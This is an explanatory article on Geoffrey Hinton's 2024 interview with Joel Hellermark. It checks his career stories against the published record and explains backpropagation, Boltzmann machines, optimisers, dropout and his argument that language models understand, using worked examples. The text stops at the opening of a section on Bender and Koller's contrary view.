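# Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 interview with Joel Hellermark of Sana

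## The interview and the background needed to follow it

In April 2024, Joel Hellermark, the head of the Swedish AI company Sana, interviewed Geoffrey Hinton on film in London. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections. Almost every well-known AI system of the 2020s contains one. The interview lasts about 45 minutes. Hinton spends most of it discussing how he came to the field, what his student Ilya Sutskever (later a co-founder of OpenAI) was like to work with, how he picks problems, and why he thinks chatbots understand what they say. Near the end he speaks briefly about the harm AI could do.

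### The two men

Hinton was born in London in 1947, studied at Cambridge, and went to Edinburgh in 1972 as a graduate student in AI. "I have been working on neural networks ever since," he told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, adding that for a long time they did not work very well. The journalist David Remnick, introducing him in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, called the work "an obscure and seemingly fruitless effort for a long while".

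Hinton's reputation rests first on work from the 1980s. In 1986 he published a paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams that made backpropagation widely known, and nearly all large neural networks now learn by that method. He and Terry Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units that learns in a different way. He worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and then for decades at the University of Toronto. He also worked at Google from 2013 to 2023, and left so that he could speak freely about AI. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

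Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, six months after the London recording. He shared it with the physicist John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Fortune (2024) reported that he thanked Sejnowski and Rumelhart as mentors and credited his Toronto students. In the telephone call recorded in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton Interview* (2024), the caller asked whether he was a computer scientist or a physicist. "I am someone who doesn't really know what field he's in," Hinton replied, adding that he would like to understand how the brain works. He had told Hellermark much the same, which explains why he so often ends up discussing the brain when he answers questions about computers.

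Hinton's recollections are valuable because he worked on neural networks from the 1970s to the 2000s, when, by his own account, very few people did. The field's small size also makes some of his stories hard to check, since they may have only one other witness.

Hellermark is about fifty years younger than Hinton. He taught himself to program in C at 13 and started a video-recommendation company at 16, according to *Joel Hellermark*, his speaker profile from the Finnish technology conference Slush. He founded Sana in 2016, aged 19, according to the page for a later summit where he interviewed Hinton again (Sana, 2026). Sana sells software that businesses use to train employees and help them find information. Workday, an American maker of personnel and finance software, completed its purchase of Sana in November 2025, with Hellermark still in charge of Sana (Workday, 2025). So Hellermark knew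 the field well, admired Hinton, and had a commercial interest in people thinking highly of AI.

### The recording and its versions

The interview was recorded in April 2024 at the "Royal Institute of Great Britain", according to Sana's notes to the podcast edition, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2025). This is presumably the Royal Institution, the London body known for its public science lectures. Sana first showed an edited version on 15 May 2024 at its AI summit in Stockholm, where the programme listed it as "Geoffrey's thesis". The long version went online on 20 May. On 26 June 2025, Sana reissued it under a new title in its podcast *Strange Loop*, as part of a summer series of archive episodes.

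The interview dates from the spring of 2024, though a listener who comes to the podcast first could easily think it took place in 2025. The date matters for understanding Hinton's remarks about current systems and his forecasts about what bigger models would do. When he talks about current systems, he usually has GPT-4 in mind, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

### How a neural network learns

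According to the transcript in Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, Hinton explained the basic idea to Hellermark in under half a minute. The brain has many neurons. Each one collects inputs, weights them, and gives an output that depends on the weighted total. The remaining problem is how to change the weights so that the whole system does something useful, which Hinton said "seems like a fairly simple question."

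A weight, in an artificial network, is the adjustable strength of one connection. Take a single unit with two inputs, 1 and 2, whose connections have weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0

Real units then apply a non-linear rule to this total, so the output no longer rises in strict proportion to the inputs. One common rule replaces any negative total with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, so here the output stays at 1.0. Without a non-linear rule, stacking layers would gain nothing, because the whole stack would amount to one weighted sum.

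Suppose the right answer for this example was 2. The error is often measured as the square of the difference, which here is (1 − 2)² = 1. To reduce it, we need to know which way to move each weight and how much each one matters. The gradient provides this by listing, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were raised slightly. Calculus gives −2 for the first weight and −4 for the second. Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error, and the second has twice the effect because its input is twice as large. For example, raising the second weight from 0.25 to 0.26 changes the output to 1.02 and lowers the error to about 0.96, a drop of roughly four times the change in the weight.

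The learning step moves each weight a little way against its entry in the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.1 to 0.6 and the second by 0.2 to 0.45. The unit now computes

0.6 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.5

and the error has fallen from 1 to 0.25. Training a network consists of doing this over and over with different examples, and the name for the procedure is gradient descent. It comes with no guarantee of finding the best possible weights. The lecturer in a 2024 course from MIT OpenCourseWare warns that the descent may stop at a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes matters worse although better settings exist further off, and that often nobody knows how much better they are.

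A single unit is easy because its weights act directly on the answer. In a network with many layers, most weights act only through other units, and the difficulty is to work out how much of the final error each of these buried weights is responsible for. Suppose that the second input above, the 2, was itself the output of an earlier unit, which produced it by multiplying an input of 4 by a weight of 0.5. Before the learning step, each unit of increase in the final output would have changed the error at a rate of −2. The final output rises by 0.25 for every unit of increase in the earlier unit's output, and that output rises by 4 for every unit of increase in its weight. Multiplying along the path gives

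−2 × 0.25 × 4 = −2

as the gradient entry for the buried weight. Backpropagation is this calculation carried out for the whole network: it computes the gradient by working backwards from the error through the layers, reusing at each layer what it worked out for the one after. The alternative would be to nudge every weight in turn and rerun the network each time, which is hopeless with billions of weights. Backpropagation gets all the entries in one backward sweep, at a cost of the same order as running the network forwards once or twice. The mathematics is the chain rule from a first calculus course, and Hinton is almost apologetic about it. He called the method "ordinary and sensible" in the interview, in contrast to the Boltzmann machine, which he finds far more beautiful.

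### What a language model is trained to do

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Each piece is a word or fragment of a word, which the network represents as a list of numbers, called an embedding, because it can only compute with numbers. Given the words "she put the kettle on the", it produces a probability for every piece in its vocabulary. Suppose the next word is "stove" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1. The error, usually measured as minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is about 2.3. With a probability of 0.5, it would have been about 0.7. Backpropagation computes the gradient, the weights change slightly, and training continues with the next piece of text.

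Nobody has to label the examples, because the right answer is always the next piece of the text. Companies can therefore train these models on a large part of the public internet. To write something new, a program picks a piece that the network predicts is likely, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers also train a chatbot's model further, on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, to make it follow instructions.

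The training objective doesn't specify grammar, facts or reasoning, so a model learns any of these only because they improve its predictions. Hinton thinks that prediction at this level requires real understanding, which is his most disputed claim in the interview.

### The course of the conversation

The timestamps in Sana's transcript show where the 45 minutes went.

| Time | Subject | Minutes, roughly |
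|---|---|---|
| 0:30–5:05 | Cambridge, Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon; early collaborators | 4½ |
| 5:05–8:56 | Sutskever, and what larger networks made possible | 4 |
| 8:56–21:25 | How language models work; understanding, reasoning, creativity, language and thought | 12½ |
| 21:25–29:03 | Graphics chips and other hardware; networks compared with brains | 7½ |
| 29:03–31:14 | Whether machines can have feelings | 2 |
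| 31:14–36:51 | Analogies that influenced him; choosing problems; what he got wrong | 5½ |
| 36:51–39:56 | Effects on society, good and bad | 3 |
| 39:56–45:45 | AI as a research assistant; choosing students; intuition; the direction of the field; what he is proudest of | 6 |

Hinton and Hellermark spend far more time on how models work than on any other subject. Hinton talks about society for about three minutes, a good part of it on medicine and new materials. He spends perhaps a minute and a half on harm and on whether anyone could slow the field down. At the end, Hellermark asks what questions occupy him most now, and Hinton's answer, "What should I watch on Netflix?", gives a fair idea of the interview's tone.

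Hellermark never asked Hinton outright about danger, so the share of the interview given to each topic doesn't measure what Hinton cared about in 2024. Hellermark asked whether Hinton used to imagine the benefits, then which applications looked most promising, then whether slowing down might deprive society of some of the gains. Hinton brought up harm himself in answering each of the first two questions.

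### How far to trust the record

The transcript is machine-generated and has many errors. Sana warns readers of "unintentionally inaccurate or amusing errors thanks to AI". Terry Sejnowski appears as "Terry Sinofsky", and David MacKay, the British physicist who died in 2016, appears as "David McKee". MacKay is the young researcher to whom Hinton offered a job after five minutes at a conference poster. "Boltzmann machines" appears several times as "both machines", though in the passage about what makes Hinton proudest, the correct name appears one sentence before the wrong one.

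The transcript's errors in names do little harm, but other errors change the meaning. It quotes Hinton as saying there is no reason why "decisions" can't have feelings, where the context calls for "these things", meaning AI systems. It also has him describing an idealised logical language as one with no "bigotry", which must be "ambiguity". Anyone relying on his exact wording should check it against the video or a second transcript.

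Sana's own quotations need the same care. Its page for the Stockholm summit quotes Hinton, in two sentences, rejecting the idea that GPT-4 only regurgitates what it has learned. In the transcript, he says "it" instead of naming the model and includes an extra phrase about pasting text together. The meaning is the same, but the page's version was evidently polished or taken from a different cut.

The long version may not be complete either. Hellermark asks whether an AI assistant that had known someone all their life would feel something when that person died, and Hinton begins, "Yes. I think they can have feelings too." He then says that the idea of an inner theatre, a private stage on which experiences appear, is as wrong for feelings as it is for perception. But nothing earlier in the transcript discusses perception in that way, or anything else that "too" could refer to. The podcast notes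 also list a discussion of "subjective experience", a phrase that never occurs in the transcript. The most likely explanation is that an editor removed a passage on perception, but this is an inference from the wording, and the two men may have discussed the subject before filming began. Hellermark refers elsewhere to things they had talked about "previously", including the idea of people as analogy machines, and those discussions are missing as well. Either way, the absence of a topic from the recording is weak evidence that they never discussed it.

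Even a perfect transcript would only record what Hinton, at 76, told a friendly host about his own life. That is the best evidence of how he feels about his work, as when he says he is proudest of the learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines, "even if it's wrong". But his story about what a student said in his office some twenty years earlier needs checking against papers, dates or the student's account, because such stories get neater as people remember and retell them. Hinton himself warned, before explaining how he chooses problems, that researchers' accounts of their own methods probably bear little relation to what they really do.

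Hinton's scientific convictions need outside evidence too, however much he knows. He told Hellermark that he and Sejnowski had been convinced that the Boltzmann machine was how the brain worked, and that he now thinks it is not.

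## Hinton's account of his career, checked against the record

### From Cambridge to Pittsburgh

Hinton told Hellermark that he studied physiology at Cambridge to learn how the brain worked, and was disappointed that the course explained only how neurons conduct signals. He then tried philosophy to learn how the mind worked, and was disappointed again. He didn't mention that he graduated in experimental psychology, according to the introduction to his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, in December 2024.

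Hinton has given two accounts of what first drew him to the brain, which may both be true but rest only on his word. In London he credited a book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, about how brains learn the strengths of connections, and another by the mathematician John von Neumann. Eight months later, in the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he credited a school friend who came in one day around 1965 talking about holograms and memories spread across the brain.

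Hinton told Hellermark that Edinburgh was "more interesting" because he could at least test theories by simulating them. Two months later, he gave the University of Edinburgh a much rougher account of his time there. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just given up on neural networks in favour of symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by applying logical rules to strings of symbols. Almost all their meetings were arguments, and many were shouting matches. Hinton kept asking for another six months to make his networks work. He thinks he survived only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society.

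Hinton's central claim in all these stories is that he backed neural networks when hardly anyone else did, and an outside witness confirms that he already believed in them in 1983. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, recalls meeting an obscure computer scientist who argued for machines modelled loosely on the brain and said "massive parallelism" with great energy. Wright's memory is four decades old, but he published an article at the time and has since reread it. The phrase also fits the title of a paper from that June, Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski's *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (1983).

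The record is less clear about what he expected to come of it. Wright doubts that even Hinton saw in 1983 that a network could learn the meanings of words from text alone, without anyone building them in. Hinton's recollections suggest otherwise. He told the University of Edinburgh that he had arrived there planning a system called LUDWIG, short for "Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar". But he never built it, and his ambition to have a machine learn language doesn't mean he foresaw how one would.

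### The Boltzmann machine

While Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon, his main collaborator was Terry Sejnowski, at Johns Hopkins. Hinton told Hellermark that about once a month one of them drove the 250 miles between Pittsburgh and Baltimore, and they spent the weekend working on Boltzmann machines. Their papers confirm the collaboration but not the drives. *Optimal Perceptual Inference* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983) and *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) both list Hinton at Carnegie Mellon and Sejnowski at Johns Hopkins. Hinton didn't mention David Ackley, the 1985 paper's first author, in the London interview.

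Each unit in a Boltzmann machine is either on or off. It adds up the weights of its connections to the units that are currently on, and the total *x* sets its chance of being on:

chance of being on = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total of 2 gives a chance of 88%, a total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. The randomness lets the network escape a poor interpretation of its input and find a better one. Some units, called visible, hold the data, such as the pixels of an image. The others are hidden, and the network has to learn how to use them.

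Learning has two phases. In the first, the visible units hold real data while the hidden units switch on and off until their long-run statistics settle. In the second, the network runs freely with no data, which Hinton likens to dreaming. The rule for each weight is

change in weight = step size × (fraction of time both units are on with data − fraction without)

Suppose two units are on together half the time when the network has data, and the weight between them starts at 0. Running freely, each behaves like a fair coin, so they are on together a quarter of the time. With a step size of 1, the weight rises by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Now they are on together about 30% of the time in the free phase, so the next rise is 0.2. The steps go on shrinking until the weight reaches about 1.1, where the two fractions match and learning stops. (A full machine also learns how readily each unit comes on by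 itself, which this example leaves out.)

cybertronai's *4-2-4 encoder* reproduces a small test from the 1985 paper that illustrates what the rule can do. The network has two groups of four visible units, and in each of four training patterns one unit in the first group is on together with its partner in the second. The groups are connected only through two hidden units. Two on-off units have exactly four combinations, so the network must learn to use a different combination for each pattern, with no assignment specified in advance.

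The method is elegant because, as Hinton explained in his Nobel lecture, the difference between the two fractions captures everything about the other weights that matters for changing a given one. Backpropagation needs a separate backward pass that carries a different kind of quantity from the forward pass, and it is hard to see how a brain would do that. By Hinton's account, he and Sejnowski were so sure they had found the brain's method that they agreed in the 1980s to split the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine if only one of them got it. When Hinton won the physics prize, he offered Sejnowski half of the Boltzmann share. According to *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Sejnowski refused, and the money went into a prize in his name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

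As its weights grow, a large Boltzmann machine takes far too long to settle. According to Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Hinton co-developed a shortcut in 2002 that trains a modified version efficiently. This version has no connections between hidden units, so they settle in a single step once the network has data. In a procedure known as pre-training, researchers then stacked these machines to find good starting weights for deep networks, which they went on to train with backpropagation. Google began using speech recognition built this way around 2012. Soon afterwards, people found other ways to choose starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines.

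Hinton's verdict in London, "Maybe hopeless in practice", is therefore a bit hard on the modified version. In Stockholm he compared it to an enzyme, which helps a reaction along and then is no longer needed. He also told that audience that he still expects the brain's learning to involve some kind of unlearning during sleep. This makes his pride in the algorithm understandable. He told Hellermark that he enjoyed developing it more than anything else, and it was meant to answer what he still calls the most important question, how the brain gets gradients.

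### Sutskever's question

Hinton was programming in his office, probably on a Sunday, when he heard an urgent knock. It was a student, Ilya Sutskever, who said he was cooking fries over the summer and would rather work in Hinton's lab. Hinton suggested that he make an appointment, and Sutskever asked if they could talk now. Hinton gave him the 1986 paper on backpropagation. A week later Sutskever came back and said he hadn't understood it. Hinton was disappointed, because backpropagation is only the chain rule. Sutskever explained that he had understood that part, but couldn't see why Hinton didn't give the gradient to "a sensible function optimizer".

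No paper can confirm the knock or the fries, and Hinton didn't tell the story to the Edinburgh interviewers. But the question led to a line of published work.

Backpropagation computes the gradient but doesn't determine how to use it to change the weights. Suppose the error is 50x² + 0.5y², where *x* and *y* are the distances of two weights from their best values, so the gradient entries are 100x and y. Any step size above 0.02 makes *x* overshoot by more each time, so the steps have to be small. At 0.01, gradient descent corrects *x* in one step but reduces *y* by only 1% per step, and it needs about 230 steps to cut *y* to a tenth. A better optimiser would also use the curvature, the rate at which each gradient entry changes, which here is 100 for *x* and 1 for *y*. Dividing each entry by its curvature gives the changes that bring both weights to their best values in a single step.

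For a network with *N* weights, however, the full curvature information is a table of *N* × *N* numbers, far too many to store. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, avoided this problem by never constructing the table. In the simplest form of the method, the program computes the gradient at two nearby points, and the difference shows how the gradient changes in the direction from one point to the other. A standard routine then uses a manageable number of these measurements to compute a good step.

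James Martens, a student at Toronto, tested this on networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. He compared his results with those of Hinton's method, which used stacked Boltzmann machines for pre-training. On artificial images of curves, Martens cut the error on new images from 0.82 to 0.20, starting from random weights. On new images of handwritten digits and faces, the two methods performed about equally well. Still, the result meant that deep networks could learn without pre-training, and it helped to end the use of Boltzmann machines for that purpose. Martens thanked Hinton and Sutskever for suggestions.

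Hinton described to Hellermark a 2011 paper, *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, in which he, Sutskever and Martens trained a recurrent network to predict text one character at a time. A recurrent network updates an internal state as it reads, which lets it carry information forward. This one had 1,500 hidden units and 4.9 million weights. The training texts, from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and machine learning papers, were about 100 megabytes each, and training on each took about five days on eight graphics chips.

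They scored it in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss and random guessing among their 86 characters would score about 6.4. On Wikipedia the network scored 1.60, roughly as if it were choosing among three equally likely characters. The best earlier method of the same kind scored 1.66. A more elaborate compression program, which also had information about words, did better than both at 1.51. The network wrote mostly grammatical nonsense. Given "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". It also closed brackets that it had opened about 30 characters earlier, which neither of the other two methods could do.

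Hinton remembered this work well. He told Hellermark that it used "a fancy optimizer", and the full title of his 2011 lecture *Modeling text using a recurrent neural network* includes the phrase "a really fancy optimizer". His phrase "remarkably well" also appears in *Learning to predict the next character using HF*, a lecture from his 2012 online course. His one slip was saying that the network predicted "the next HTML character", when the three of them had stripped out the markup first.

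A slightly disappointing answer to Sutskever's question came in 2013, when Sutskever, Martens and colleagues went back to plain gradient descent and added momentum (*On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*). With momentum, each step keeps most of the previous one, so progress builds up in directions where the gradient keeps pointing the same way. They also chose the random starting weights carefully. The table gives the errors on the training images for the same three tasks.

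| Task | Gradient descent without momentum | Best result with momentum | Improved version of Martens's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| Digits | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The choice of optimiser mattered a great deal, as Sutskever had suspected, but a simple change to the old method gave nearly all of the benefit. Hinton's remark that the question "took us quite a few years to think about" fits these dates.

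The same papers help check Hinton's story about graphics chips. He told Hellermark that a former student advised him around 2006 to try them because they are very good at multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. The student appears in the transcript as "Rick Zaleski", but is presumably the computer-vision researcher Richard Szeliski. Gaming chips made the lab's programs 30 times faster. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's chips, then wrote to Nvidia asking for a free one and got no reply. He later told the story to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who gave him one.

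The record supports Hinton's timing. Sutskever and colleagues cite software for graphics chips that a Toronto student documented in November 2009, and Martens also ran his experiments on such chips. The factor of 30, the unanswered email and the gift rest on Hinton's word. Hellermark called Hinton one of the first to think of using graphics chips, but Hinton credited his former student.

### "Make it bigger"

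Sutskever also gave more general advice, which Hinton recalled as "you just make it bigger and it'll work better." Hinton thought this "a bit of a copout", because he felt progress ought to need new ideas. He now says Sutskever was basically right. New ideas such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, helped a lot, but the scale of the data and computation mattered more. In his defence, Hinton said that nobody expected computers to get a billion times faster and that "we thought maybe 100 times."

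The 2011 paper suggests that the two views were closer than the story makes them sound. The paper, which Hinton co-wrote, ends by suggesting that with millions of units and billions of connections, "brute force alone" might be enough to do even better. But the experiments also gave him some support. Enlarging an ordinary recurrent network helped too little to be practical, so Sutskever and colleagues designed a new kind, in which each character changes how the internal state develops. At nearly equal size, the new design lowered the score on the machine-learning papers from 1.65 bits to 1.56. Training the full-sized version on about ten times as much Wikipedia text lowered its score only from 1.60 to 1.55, so at that scale the new idea helped more than the extra data, at least for a network of fixed size.

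By November 2025, Sutskever himself was calling for ideas. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He said that the supply of training text is finite and that models still generalise far worse than people do. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

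This doesn't undo Hinton's concession, which was about the past. But the two men have nearly swapped positions, since Hinton had told Hellermark that the field should go "pretty much all in" on big models trained on several kinds of data. Sutskever also had a stake in the matter. He was running Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, less than its largest rivals, and needed ideas to count for more than computing power. His remark about the next hundredfold is only a forecast, though he was very well placed to make one.

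### Choosing problems

Hinton's rule for choosing problems is to look for something everybody agrees on that feels slightly wrong. He then tries to work out why, and if possible writes a small program that shows the accepted view failing. In June 2024 he gave the University of Edinburgh nearly the same rule as his main advice to young researchers, but didn't mention writing a program.

Hinton gave Hellermark the example of dropout, which randomly turns off half of a network's units for each training example. This makes the network work worse in the short run, as he said most people would expect, but after training it performs better on new examples.

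For example, two units might add their outputs to produce an answer that should be 1. During training, dropout switches each unit off at random half the time. Afterwards both stay on, with their outputs halved. The units could contribute 1 and 1, or 10 and −8, and either pair gives exactly 1 after the halving. During training, the first pair produces 2, 1, 1 or 0, depending on which units are off, and its average squared error is 0.5. The second pair produces 2, 10, −8 or 0, with an average squared error of 41. Training therefore favours units that are useful on their own over units that need another unit to offset their output. Hinton told Hellermark that dropout "stops big, elaborate adaptations". Kiros (2013) describes it in similar terms in *Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization*, which combines dropout with Martens's optimiser.

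Dropout reduced errors in the 2012 paper that introduced it. Hinton and four Toronto colleagues tested it on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits, on which the best comparable ordinary network had made 160 errors. Silencing half the hidden units and limiting the size of the weights cut this to about 130. Silencing a fifth of the input pixels as well cut it to about 110.

Dropout is a slightly too neat example of overturning what everybody believes. Hinton himself knew that noise could help, because the Boltzmann machine had relied on it since 1983. He also told the story to illustrate his rule, and never said the rule led him to dropout.

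A better example may be the suspicion he described to Hellermark about how few timescales current networks use. Their activity changes fast and their weights change slowly, while the brain changes on many more timescales. If someone says "cucumber", a listener will recognise the word more easily through noise five minutes later, and Hinton attributes this to temporary changes in the connections, which he calls fast weights. He told the University of Edinburgh that his first talk there, in 1973, was about a network that used fast weights to remember what it had been doing while it dealt with a subtask. Nobody understood it, and he never published it, though he has found the printout. If his memory is right, he has had this suspicion for fifty years, and most of the field still hasn't taken it up. He blames efficiency, because graphics chips process many examples at once with the same weights,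 which is impossible if each example changes the weights.

### Students and intuition

When Hellermark praised his choice of problems, Hinton corrected him, saying that he and his students had done the work and that his own contribution was largely picking the students. He called even that partly luck, because so few people worked on neural networks that those few could have the best applicants. Sometimes, as with Sutskever, a short conversation was enough for him to pick a student. He also learned that some good students are technically very strong without being especially creative, that others are the reverse, and that a lab needs both.

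Asked where good intuition comes from, Hinton said that people who have it "don't stand for nonsense". He thought they hold a firm view of how the world works and reject what doesn't fit it, while people who try to absorb everything end up with a framework too vague to be useful. He admitted that the habit of rejecting things can lead to "fatal flaws", and gave his own belief in Boltzmann machines as an example.

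That example is more damaging than he made it sound. By his own account, the habit made him equally certain about neural networks, where he was right, and about the Boltzmann machine as a theory of the brain, where he now thinks he was wrong. His certainty didn't help him tell which idea was right. He told Hellermark that people with good intuitions should trust them and that for people with bad ones it doesn't matter what they do. The remark is funny, but it doesn't help a student who doesn't know whether her intuitions are good.

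Hinton's Edinburgh stories contain a second case. Longuet-Higgins, who liked things neat and disliked probabilities, also had a strong framework. He listened to Hinton, understood him and told him that the approach was wrong. Hinton recommends rejecting what doesn't fit one's framework, but doing so led a very able man to give up on neural networks. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, also thought neural networks were nonsense. But Newell wasn't certain, and he thought it good for Carnegie Mellon to have one person working on them. Hinton had a place there partly because Newell, a senior colleague, didn't reject what failed to fit his framework.

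Success also affects who gets asked for advice. Suppose a hundred researchers each hold on to an idea that everyone else rejects, and five turn out to be right. All hundred followed the same rule, but interviewers will come to see only the five, who will truthfully report that stubbornness worked. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton acknowledged that most such ideas are wrong. He pro­posed a better rule than the one he gave Hellermark, because it includes a condition for stopping: don't give up on the idea "until you've figured out why it's wrong."

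## The claim that language models understand, and the tests of it

### The argument from prediction

Hellermark asked why it is wrong to think of language models as predicting the next word. Hinton replied that he doesn't think it is wrong. According to Sana's transcript, he objects to the comparison with old-fashioned autocomplete, which stored triples of words. Such a program needs only a table of counts to suggest "chips" after "fish and" when that triple has occurred often.

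Nobody could extend such a table to whole questions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, which a computer can handle because most never occur. But it allows about 10^94 strings of twenty words, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, so most questions of that length are new. A program that answers them well has to work from the parts of the question and how they fit together.

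Hinton argues that training a network to predict the next word forces it to understand. When someone asks a model a question, the next word is the first word of the answer, and to predict it, he said, "you have to understand the question." He thinks models understand in much the same way as people do.

The weak point in Hinton's argument is the claim that a model would "have to" understand text to predict it well. Training favours any change that lowers the error, including shallow tricks, and no model predicts perfectly. Hinton's 2011 text model had much the same objective as GPT-4 but wrote mostly nonsense. He told Hellermark that he and his students "could never quite believe that it understood anything", although it seemed to. So the argument shows that learning to predict pushes a network towards understanding, but finding out how far a particular model got requires testing it.

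### The family trees

Hinton's confidence goes back to a tiny network from the 1980s, which he thinks was the first language model to use embeddings and backpropagation. The biography printed with his 2023 conference keynote, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, also credits him as the first to learn word embeddings by backpropagation, though speakers often supply their own biographies.

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and the other with 12 Italians. Twelve relationships, such as mother and uncle, gave 104 facts of the form "Colin, mother, Victoria". A neural network received the first two terms and had to produce the third.

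Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input made Colin more like his sister Charlotte than like any of the Italians. Each of these units connected to the same group of six units, and the six weights leading from Colin's unit determined the six numbers that made up his embedding. Each relationship got six numbers in the same way, and further layers combined the two embeddings to pick out the answer. Backpropagation adjusted all the weights together over 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts.

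Hinton then looked at what the six units for people had learned. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these features. None of the six units encoded a person's sex, probably because words like "mother" already determine the sex of the person in the answer.

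These features let the network store rules instead of separate facts. To find Colin's mother, it can look for a woman of his nationality, one generation up, in the right branch of the family. The same rule works for the Italian family. Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right the first time and three the second. Eight answers is a small sample, but a table of counts would have failed on all of them, because the right answer had never followed those two terms in training. In the four tests he displayed, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, as if it were reasoning by analogy.

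In 1986, Hinton suggested describing a unit by the set of people who activate it, to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means". By 2024, he was willing to say that language models do understand.

### The compost heap and the atom bomb

Hinton's best-known example of shared structure in a large model is the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Most people can't answer it, he said, but GPT-4 can. Both are chain reactions, though on very different scales of energy and time. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster when it has more of them.

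In the simplest version, one equation covers both:

rate of growth = *k* × amount present

The amount is heat in the heap, where *k* is small and growth takes hours or days, and the number of neutrons in the bomb, where *k* is enormous. Once a network has stored the shared pattern, it needs to store only what is growing and how fast for each new case. If a hundred such processes each take ten statements to describe, storing them separately takes 1,000 statements. Storing ten shared statements once, plus three for each process, takes 310.

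Hinton believes that big models have to compress in this way because they hold so much knowledge relative to their number of weights. He also thinks creativity comes from this compression, since a model may find common structure that no person has noticed. The family-tree network did share structure between two domains, and he could see it in the weights. GPT-4's answer is weaker evidence, because the wording of the question revealed that there was a likeness and the model's training data included a great deal about chain reactions. Hinton inferred from a good answer how the model had produced it, without looking inside the model.

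### Three views of thought, and a definition

Hinton described three views of how language relates to thinking. The first, which underlies symbolic AI, is that thinking means following rules in a tidy logical language. When he first heard this idea, it reminded him of the religious belief he had encountered at school as a child from an atheist family, and he thought both were nonsense.

The opposite view is that words turn into vectors, or lists of numbers, and that thinking happens entirely in the vectors. Translation programs worked roughly this way around 2014. A recurrent network read a sentence and accumulated its meaning in one big vector, called a thought vector, and the program produced the translation from that vector.

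Hinton now holds a third view, in which the symbols remain but each has a vector. Many layers refine these vectors by letting them interact. The word "bank" shows why this is needed. When Hinton and Sutskever were making maps of related words, "bank" belonged near both "river" and a word about money, but no single map could put it close to both. In a modern model, the vector for "bank" starts out ambiguous, and the surrounding words move it towards one meaning. Hinton noted in 1986 that the whole phrase is needed to settle the meaning of "bank", and that his network was too simple to do this.

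Hinton then defined understanding as knowing how to convert symbols into vectors and how the elements of those vectors should interact to predict the vector for the next symbol. He said this holds "both in these big language models and in our brains."

Hinton's definition of understanding makes his conclusion suspiciously easy to reach. If understanding means turning symbols into vectors that predict well, then the 1986 network understood families, and a language model that predicts well understands too. No experiment could show otherwise under that definition.

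Hinton could reply that he is proposing a theory rather than redefining a word, much as chemists did when they identified water with H₂O. But he would then need evidence that people's brains do the same thing when they understand a sentence, and he offered Hellermark none, beyond finding it a more plausible model of human thought than the other two. So he hasn't shown that models understand as people do, but his account of what understanding might be can be tested by asking whether models have useful internal structure and whether they can apply what they seem to know.

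### Can text alone provide meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define understanding differently, as recovering what a speaker intends to communicate. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and the speaker's intention, which concerns something outside language. A system trained only on form has no access to that intention, so they conclude that it can't learn meaning.

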